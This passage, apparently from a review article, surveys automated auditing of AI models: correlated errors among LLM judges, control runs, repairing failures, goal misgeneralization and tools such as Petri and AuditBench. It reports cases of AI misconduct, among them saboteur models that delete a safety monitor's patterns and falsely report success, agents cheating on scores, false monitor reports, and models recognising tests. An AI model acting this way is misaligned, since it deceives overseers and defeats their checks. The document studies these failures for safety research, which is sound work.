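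Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 across nine judges and 39 models. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% to 41%.

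Both teams also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. This is a problem for auditors that rely on the strongest available models, though wrong answer keys may explain part of the similarity. If a benchmark marks the wrong option as correct, accurate models will all choose the right one and appear to share an error.

More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

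*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This comparison is not very convincing evidence of shared misconceptions. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, any two forecasters who always say 50% will have perfectly correlated errors.

A panel of judges therefore provides less evidence than its size suggests. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a panel of *k* judges is worth

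*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine, which makes it worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

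The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models, so mixing models reduces the correlation but leaves much of it. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of responses, the auditor should treat the result as 100 observations, not 1,000, because counting every vote separately can change the statistical conclusion.

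Auditors of vision-language models should also check for shared image encoders, because models from different companies may use the same one and miss the same details. VLTest's judge shares neither a model family nor an image encoder with the models it tests. This precaution is sensible, but the evidence on language models suggests that some shared mistakes will remain. Whenever possible, at least one step should rely on something other than a model's judgement, such as human labels or a program that counts words.

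### How often audits report failures that don't exist

Running a complete auditor, including its verifier, on a model known to be free of a failure would directly test for false alarms, but most published tests use models that have the failure. The clearest exception is the mixed-set control by Truetsch and colleagues, though the system that raised false alarms in 35% of cases had no separate verifier.

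An auditor that uses held-out tests and corrects for multiple testing should do much better. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* reports that no description passed on the Persona prompts in any of the unlearning audit's three runs, and cites this as evidence that its auditor doesn't invent differences. The result is encouraging, but the two models were not identical, so nobody knows how many descriptions should have passed. If they had been identical, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have limited the chance of accepting any description to about 5% per run, so a correctly working test would normally have accepted none in three runs anyway.

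False reports of individual errors are more common. *VLTest* found that checking the expected answers removed a fifth of the counted failures. Similarly, 19% of AuditDM's disagreements turned out on inspection to involve ambiguous or unanswerable questions. About a fifth of the failures in such a list will therefore be false. If these have a common cause, such as badly worded counting questions, a proposer that reads the list may describe them as a weakness of the subject model.

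### Control runs

Shuffling the error labels is the most generally useful control. The auditor keeps the same images but randomly reassigns which ones count as errors, keeping the number of errors in each class the same. It then repeats the whole audit, including the proposal step. Any description accepted in a shuffled audit is false. If 20 shuffled audits produce an average of three accepted descriptions and the real audit produces 12, about a quarter of those 12 may be false.

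Shuffling doesn't detect mistakes that the verifier shares with the classifier. In the bird example, the verifier's 40 mistakes would no longer coincide with the classifier's errors after shuffling, so the false gap would disappear and the control would show no problem. Only checking the verifier by hand on the original errors and successes can reveal the shared mistakes.

When the audit compares two models, the equivalent control is to compare a model with itself. The auditor generates two sets of responses from the same model and treats one as if it came from a modified version. Both sets must go through the same processing as in the real audit, because a different length limit or a leftover formatting mark could distinguish them. If the auditor occasionally accepts a difference between the sets, this may be due to chance, but repeated acceptances point to a fault in the auditor.

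SAIA's benchmark could provide a similar control for image models. Setting α to 0 would remove a detector's dependence on the chosen attribute but leave everything else unchanged. The share of runs in which SAIA still reported that attribute would directly measure false alarms.

An auditor that finds nothing also needs a control, because it may have missed failures that exist. Planting a known failure tests whether the auditor can detect it and describe it correctly. In the persona experiment, an average of 34.6 of 35 descriptions passed the blind test, which alone would have made the auditor look almost perfect, but only 65% of the clusters produced a description that named the persona.

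Planted failures should be about as rare and as weak as the failures the audit is meant to find. At least one should be unlikely to occur to the proposer, such as a detector biased toward ties worn by women, because the proposer might name a familiar bias by guessing. If a description attributes an error to a combination of image and text changes, as in VLTest, the auditor also needs to test each change alone, since either might cause the error by itself.

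## Repairing a model from a description of its failure

A training program needs examples with labels or weights, so it can't directly use a description such as "the classifier labels waterbirds as landbirds when the background is land". A verifier can turn the description into labels by deciding which training images fit it. Each image then has a label for its background as well as its class. The engineer can drop or repeat images until every combination of class and background is equally common, give the rare combinations more weight, or collect or generate more images of them.

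Each combination is a group, and the usual measure of success is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, over all images. Because that average can hide a rare group, Sagawa and colleagues replaced it with the largest average loss of any group:

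minimise over *θ*: max over groups *g* of (average loss of model *θ* on the images in *g*).

Suppose adjusting the classifier changes the losses as follows. The shares come from the Waterbirds training set, and the losses are invented.

| Group | Share of images | Loss before | Loss after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 73% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
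| Waterbird on land | 1% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average over all images | | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Ordinary training would reject this adjustment because the average loss rises. Group-robust training would accept it because the largest loss halves.

The program keeps a weight for each group. At every step it multiplies each weight by exp(*η* × the group's loss), where *η* sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups that the classifier handles badly therefore gain weight until it improves on them. But a large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves nothing to improve, so Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularisation to stop the network from fitting the training images perfectly.

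### Groups without human labels

Group-robust training normally needs someone to label the background of every training image. Kim and colleagues get these labels from B2T's keywords. They put the keywords that score above 1.0 into prompts such as "a photo of a bird in the forest". CLIP then assigns each training image to the group with the closest prompt. The groups are land and water for Waterbirds, and men and everyone else for CelebA.

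LADDER, by Ghosh and colleagues, repairs several failures at once. For each hypothesis, it converts an image's similarity to the test sentences into a probability and marks the attribute as present if the probability is above 0.5. It then builds a balanced set from held-out validation images and retrains only the classifier's last layer on that set. This produces one last layer per hypothesis, such as one that relies less on oceans and another that relies less on bamboo forests. For a new image, LADDER uses the layer whose hypothesis fits the image best.

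The table compares both repairs with methods that use the true group labels. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) also retrains the last layer on balanced data.

| Results from | Training | Waterbirds: worst group / average | CelebA: worst group / average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Ordinary | 62.6% / 97.3% | 47.7% / 94.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | Group-robust, B2T's groups | 90.7% / 92.1% | 90.4% / 93.2% |
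| Kim and colleagues | Group-robust, true groups | 89.9% / 91.5% | 90.0% / 93.3% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Ordinary | 69.1% / 88.2% | 62.2% / 94.1% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | LADDER | 91.4% / 93.1% | 88.9% / 89.8% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Group-robust, true groups | 87.1% / 88.8% | 88.1% / 91.4% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | DFR, true groups | 88.2% / 92.3% | 87.1% / 89.3% |

B2T's groups worked as well as the true ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that B2T's groups did slightly better because the human labels contain mistakes, but the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Kim and colleagues chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. If they used the true groups to calculate that accuracy, the repair still needed some human labels.

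LADDER's labels are unlikely to be more accurate than the true ones, so its advantage over DFR probably comes from covering several attributes. Ghosh and colleagues also applied LADDER's repair to slices found by Domino and FACTS, and worst-group accuracy was lower than with LADDER's own slices. This is good evidence that LADDER's descriptions contribute to the result, because the repair method was the same.

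Average accuracy on CelebA falls in both papers, but on Waterbirds it falls in one and rises in the other, probably because the papers weight the groups differently. Suppose ordinary training gives 99% accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings and 75% on birds in unusual surroundings, and a repair changes these to 93% and 91%. If 95% of the images show the usual surroundings, as in the training set, the average falls from 97.8% to 92.9%. If only half do, it rises from 87% to 92%. Whether a repair is worth making therefore depends on which images the classifier will receive in use.

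For the medical datasets, Ghosh and colleagues define the worst group as patients who have the disease but lack the shortcut. On one mammogram dataset, LADDER raised accuracy on that group from 45.6% to 82.5%. But a classifier that reported disease in everyone would score 100% on this measure. The AUROC over all patients, which doesn't depend on the classifier's threshold for reporting disease, fell from 86.9% to 86.2%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the classifier reporting disease more often.

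Accurate groups can't make up for missing examples. Kim and colleagues tested B2T on cats and dogs from MetaShift, varying the share of images that showed animals in unusual settings. When that share was 12%, worst-group accuracy was 50.0% with ordinary training, 74.5% with B2T's groups and 77.8% with the true groups. When it was 1%, the figures were 37.5%, 51.6% and 52.6%. At 1%, new images would probably help more than better group labels.

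### Stating a rule or generating the failures

For language models, the engineer may be able to state the correction directly. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*. One of their patches tells a sentiment classifier that something described as "the bomb" is good. A gate estimates the probability *g* that the patch applies to a text, and an interpreter predicts the label on the assumption that it does:

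final prediction = *g* × interpreter's prediction + (1 − *g*) × original prediction.

If the original model gives a review a 20% chance of being positive, the interpreter gives it 95%, and *g* is 0.9, the final probability is 87.5%. Between one and seven patches raised accuracy by about one to four percentage points on slices of a sentiment dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning could need as many as 100 labelled examples to match this.

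The gate does the same job as a verifier, so a patch fails if the gate applies it to the wrong texts. Murty and colleagues had to train their model to use patches, whereas a current chat model can usually follow a rule in its prompt. But the rule has to stay in the prompt, and the model may ignore it. To make the change last, developers can now have an agent turn the description of the failure into training data. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) present an agent that fine-tunes language models with little human involvement. They report that it reduced political bias, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse).

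Researchers can also skip the description and train a model on the failures themselves. Liu and colleagues did this with the questions and images that AuditDM generated. They report improvements for every model they retrained, across 16 benchmarks, and a 3-billion-parameter model that outperformed its 28-billion-parameter counterpart. These gains show that the generated data was useful, but a benchmark average doesn't show which weaknesses the training removed. AuditDM's ambiguous and unanswerable questions are also more harmful in training than in an audit, because they could teach a model to guess.

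### Automated alignment researchers

The largest test of automated repair so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, received a short definition of one failure and the names of three to five benchmarks that measure it. The agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They couldn't use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

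For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to perfection that the method closes:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Raising a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score 0%, although the ordinary average would be 60%.

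| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect the text | 60% |
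| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

For each failure, models trained with the highest-scoring methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark that the agents never had access to. They usually did better in Petri, an automated audit that invents new conversations, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for a single benchmark did not lead to improvements elsewhere, so a failure should be defined by several different tests.

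Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit each idea without testing or revising it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The researchers might have fixed this if they had been able to run the experiments.

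The agents' advantage over human researchers also depends on whether we compare averages or best methods. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The comparison of best methods is more relevant to a developer who can try several, because the averages reflect how often a single untested idea fails.

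The repairs had side effects that the study's safeguards allowed. The check on general abilities rejected a method only if its confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's, so a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop alone could be due to chance, but if the results were independent, all ten would fall by chance only about one time in a thousand. The method that worked best against reward hacking also lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points.

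Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they report came from these attempts. However, the model that checked for cheating was also Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots as the agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that this will be a general problem, because optimisation favours the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which presents case studies from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the scores agents optimise often fail to measure what the task is meant to achieve.

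In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, training on the best set of around 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers chose that set by its score on the same audit, so the comparison favours it.

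### How a repair goes wrong

Repairing a model from an imprecise description can move the failure to another group. Suppose an engineer believes the bird classifier "fails on forest backgrounds" and adds thousands of photographs of waterbirds in forests to the training data. If these outnumber the photographs of landbirds in forests, the classifier may learn to associate forests with waterbirds and start to mislabel the landbirds. The new photographs should have included both kinds of bird, each in forests and on water.

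Correcting for one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. If the background and a nearby object each match the label in 95% of images, the classifier can still use the object as a shortcut after the backgrounds are balanced. It may then rely on the object more and do worse on images where the object is misleading. Ghosh and colleagues cite Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), who call this "a Whac-A-Mole dilemma". LADDER is designed to avoid this by using a separate last layer for each hypothesis, but it can't protect against a shortcut not covered by any hypothesis.

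Language models have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues note that training a model to behave consistently can reinforce bad tendencies it already has. When their agents repaired all ten failures together, they rejected any method that made any of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it recognise more often that it was being tested.

A repair can remove something useful. Ghosh and colleagues treat calcifications as a shortcut in their mammogram experiments, but some patterns of calcification are a sign of breast cancer. A classifier that ignored them might do better on patients without calcifications and worse on patients whose only visible sign of cancer is calcification. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that clinicians review the proposed biases before anyone corrects them.

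### Whether a successful repair proves the description

A successful repair is weak evidence for the description that led to it, because methods that use no description do almost as well. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a classifier, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first classifier got wrong. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 83.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 81.5% on CelebA. CNC, which also uses no descriptions, came within about two percentage points of the description-based B2T on both datasets.

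A false description can also select the right images by accident. The invented classifier from earlier fails on distant birds, which are more common over water. An engineer who believes that water is the problem might give images over water the same total training weight as all other images combined. Two thirds of the water images show distant birds, so distant birds' share of the training weight rises from 33% to 43%, and the classifier's errors over water fall as a result. A second repair that groups images by distance would help show which explanation is right. If distance is the real cause, that repair should do better, especially on distant birds over land.

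Kim and colleagues tested the effect of a meaningless keyword on CelebA by adding "face" to the correct keyword, "man". Worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 90.0%. This suggests that an extra, useless keyword does little harm, at least when the correct one is also present.

The B2T experiment with CLIP as a classifier is more informative. It added B2T's keywords to the prompts for each kind of bird, which requires no training. Keywords with positive scores, such as "ocean", raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.3% to 61.7%, while keywords with negative scores, such as "bird", lowered it to 45.4%. Both versions lengthened the prompts in the same way, so the difference must come from the words. Even so, the test can't distinguish the effect of the background from that of something that usually accompanies it.

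Running the audit again after the repair shows what kinds of errors remain. Kim and colleagues did this with classifiers trained on the true groups. "Man" no longer appeared among the keywords for blond people, and the score for "seagull" among landbirds fell from 3.10 to 1.85. But the score for "forest" among waterbirds fell only from 2.27 to 1.97, so the repaired classifier's mistakes on waterbirds still tended to involve forests. The score doesn't show how many mistakes remained.

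## Can an audit reveal a goal nobody anticipated?

A model can learn the wrong goal and still make few mistakes, as long as that goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour. They define *goal misgeneralization* as a failure in which an agent in an environment unlike its training environment still acts capably, but gets a low reward because it appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

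### The CoinRun agent

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. In the training levels, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent could still jump and dodge, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

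During training, "move right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on every level, so the reward favored neither goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, for example because it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

### Why the training errors contain no trace of the goal

On levels like those in training, the agent fails by dying or getting stuck. An auditor that starts from known errors would collect those failures, and its proposer might write "the agent fails on levels with several moving enemies". That description could be true, precise and easy to confirm on thousands of new levels, but it is unrelated to the coin.

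The auditor needs to test the description "the agent misses the coin when it isn't at the end of the level", but can't calculate an error-rate gap because the data has no levels with the coin anywhere else. Held-out levels don't help if they come from the same generator, since they also have the coin at the end. The Waterbirds training set had 56 waterbirds on land, so an auditor would at least have some examples to check.

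When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. In the replication, placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Training on levels that would reveal the wrong goal to an auditor may therefore also stop the agent from learning that goal.

Training errors can sometimes contain useful evidence of an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Some of its training errors would therefore reflect its reliance on location.

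### What an audit would need

To find a goal like the CoinRun agent's, an audit needs:

- inputs on which the intended goal and the learned goal lead to different behaviour
- a signal that the behaviour is unwanted
- a proposer that can think of the learned goal
- behaviour that appears in the outputs the auditor collects.

An auditor who already suspects that the coin's position matters can meet all of these requirements by moving the coin and watching what the agent does. Meeting them is harder for an auditor who doesn't suspect this.

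### Inputs that separate the goals

A CoinRun level has few parts, so an auditor with access to the level generator could change them one at a time, and would probably come to vary the coin's position without any theory about the agent. The situations a chat model may encounter have no comparable list of parts.

In Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a person writes a *seed instruction* that outlines a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the surroundings over several turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), staff get ideas for seeds from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, then try out drafts on a few models and revise them after reading the transcripts. This version had 181 seeds, 70 of them new. The auditor model improvises, so a conversation can go somewhere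 its seed didn't mention, but every conversation starts from a person's guess about what might go wrong.

Improvisation also makes it harder to tell which circumstance caused a behaviour. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that, by default, Petri's auditor makes up new data and user replies on every run. An experimenter can move the coin without changing the rest of a CoinRun level, but two Petri runs from the same seed may differ in dozens of ways.

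A program can also search for the inputs. Abstractive red-teaming, a method Anthropic published in March 2026, searches for categories of user requests that reliably make a model act out of character. The method relies less on people to imagine the situation, although someone still has to define what counts as out of character.

### A signal that something is wrong

The reward in CoinRun reveals the problem less clearly than one might expect. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that after the coin had moved, a standard agent still got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, the standard agent's result would look like partial success. Many coins lie on the way to the end of the level, and the standard agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

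A wrong goal may barely affect the reward. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when they became plentiful, the agent made detours to collect all of them before it opened the last chest, although half were useless. Often this only delayed the reward, so it would be hard to tell from the total score that the agent had learned to value keys.

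A chat model in use has no reward to check, so an auditor needs a judge. Most judges score a transcript for problems that someone has named, such as deception. A more general score may be better for problems nobody has named, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues found in a blind test (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it. When one version had to fix a crashing safety monitor, it deleted the patterns the monitor searched for and reported that the service was working again.

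The researchers ran Petri on the three saboteurs and two benign models, using about 700 seeds. A human researcher then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would do about 3% of the time. Petri's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was hard to pick out among thousands of transcripts because even the benign models misbehaved fairly often in other ways.

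The researcher found many of the incriminating transcripts by looking at those that scored high for "unprompted bizarre behavior". An auditor can use this score without a theory of what is wrong, so it is a promising signal of an unanticipated goal. But the researcher still had to read the transcripts, and he knew he was looking for saboteurs.

### A proposer that can think of the goal

The same behaviour can fit several goals. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both explain why the CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "move right".

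The agent's *critic*, the component that estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, instead assigned the highest value to being next to the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates. An auditor that looked only at the critic would have described the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. Let *τ* be the agent's path through the environment and *R* a possible goal. The probability of the path for a goal-directed agent is

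*p*(*τ* | agent) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) × *η*(*R*),

where the sum covers every goal under consideration and *η*(*R*) is the goal's prior probability. If this is higher than the probability of the path under policies that pursue no goal, and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. The probability of a particular goal, given the path, is proportional to *p*(*τ* | *R*) × *η*(*R*).

A test for whether a policy is pursuing a goal was tried on a small grid where every accessible square was a possible goal. It gave a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that went to where the goal had been in training, and 0.067 for one that simply got stuck. However, the test sums over a list of possible goals, so a goal missing from the list gets a probability of zero, however well it explains the policy's path. This is a problem for language models, because nobody can list every goal one might have.

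A language model can propose goals during an audit, so it doesn't need a complete list of them beforehand. Researchers test how well this works by hiding a goal in a model and asking an auditor to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a language model trained to exploit biases in *reward models*, which score a language model's responses during training. The model also learned to conceal what it was doing, and four human teams investigated it (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Three of the teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

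Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later tested an automated investigator on the same model. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the gain may come from more attempts rather than better reasoning.

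The result may also be too optimistic, because the researchers developed the agent on the same exercise they used to test it. The exercise is still a useful approximation of the search for an unanticipated goal, since the investigators didn't know what the objective was, although they did know there was something to find.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing auditors on one hidden objective can't show how well they do in general. AuditBench therefore has 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to admit it.

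The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates a model and then submits ten guesses, which makes success easier than if it could submit only one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has a second language model write varied inputs for the model being audited, raised this to 58.0%.

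Giving the agent transcripts from Petri's default seeds lowered the success rate to 30.9%, though the effect varied by behaviour. With the transcripts, the agent recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in 37, down from 60. The default seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read the transcripts spent much of their effort on ideas from them, such as self-preservation.

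A tool can produce good evidence when researchers test it alone and still fail to help an agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". The agent may use the tool too little or badly, follow a false lead, or fail to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. In one case, Petri's summaries described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The agents read this as sycophancy, a more familiar problem, and missed the planted behaviour. A goal that nobody anticipated would be especially easy to misread this way.

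The success rate also depended on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has picked up an unintended goal in ordinary training. Narrow training may leave clearer traces than the gradual emergence of a goal, in which case all 56 models are too easy a test. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

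AuditBench also can't reward an agent for finding a problem that nobody planted. It keeps the quirks that the original model already had, so an agent could correctly report one of them and still fail.

### Behaviour that reaches the outputs

An auditor that reads only a model's responses can't find a goal that doesn't affect them. This is why model diffing missed the planted assumption that users are female. Access to more than the responses can help. In the hidden-objective exercise, Anthropic found that success depended mainly on tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity.

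A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Petri 2.0* introduced more realistic seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. But they also made opportunities to misbehave come later in the conversation and stand out less, so some models overlooked them.

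*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how often audit transcripts pass for real ones. In audits for reward hacking, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the share that passed from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models' rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. This could mean that artificial tests are good enough for measuring this behaviour, or that the improved tests were still too artificial to make a difference.

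Petri 3.0 makes audits more realistic with Dish, an add-on that Anthropic describes as running the audited model with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in actual use. Petri also now works with Bloom, a tool for studying one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs when this version came out in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

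Making tests more realistic doesn't solve the CoinRun problem and may make it worse. The CoinRun agent isn't deceptive, and on realistic levels, with the coin at the end, it does exactly what its developers want. Its goal shows only on unusual levels, such as those with the coin elsewhere. An audit therefore needs some tests that closely resemble ordinary use, in case the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and others that deliberately differ from ordinary use.

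### Behaviours that nobody planted

Success on planted behaviours shows that an auditor can find something a model's developers chose to hide. Fewer published audits have found a behaviour that nobody planted.

| Behaviour | Model | How it came to light | What people had specified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drifting into a state of "spiritual bliss" | Claude Opus 4 | Hundreds of automated conversations before release | A broad search for concerning behaviour |
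| Taking unrequested actions, then misrepresenting them | Grok 4 | Petri 2.0 | Scenarios, and scores for initiative and deception |
| Giving a false report while acting as a monitor | An internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The blind test for saboteurs | Scenarios, and scores for misbehaviour |
| Using more tables | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preview | Model diffing | A broad prompt bank |
| Mentioning goblins and gremlins | GPT-5.1 and later | Word use after release | Nothing |

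The "spiritual bliss" finding is the best example of an automated audit finding something strange. The agent behind it had also found seven of ten planted behaviours in a controlled test, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. Anthropic credits the agent with finding the behaviour, but doesn't show that people would have missed it without the agent.

The Grok finding is more relevant to safety but less surprising. Petri already scored models for deceiving users and for unprompted initiative, and Grok 4 had a high score for deception. The pattern connecting the two was new, and Anthropic found it by examining the transcripts. Many published cases are similar. In July 2026, Anthropic presented case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. Nobody planted these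 behaviours, but researchers were already looking for sabotage and deception.

In this case, people first noticed ChatGPT's goblin habit while using it, and the investigation followed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. The cause was a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so it averaged almost 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes.

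This is only partly a case of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues distinguish that term from cases where the reward itself is wrong and the model scores well by following it, as happened with the Nerdy personality. The habit's spread to other modes fits the term better, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes it as a reward generalising to unrelated situations. A simple count of words in the old and new models' responses might have caught the habit before release, if the prompts had included the Nerdy personality. OpenAI says the investigation led to new tools for auditing model behaviour.

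These cases give some hope because broad automated conversations can reveal behaviours no one described in advance, and a developer can run thousands of such conversations before each release. The judge doesn't have to name the problem correctly, as long as it marks the transcript as bizarre and a person then reads it.

The case for scepticism is stronger for goals. All five behaviours in the table are visible in what the models wrote, and none of the findings includes an experiment like the permeable wall, which would show what the model was pursuing. The published cases also leave out whatever the audits missed.

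Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues could provide a fairer test. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. The researchers created the ambiguity, but training determined which feature the agent followed. An auditor given only the trained agent and the maze generator, with no hint that colour or shape mattered, would have to come up with the choice between the gem and the line itself. The researchers could still check its answer.
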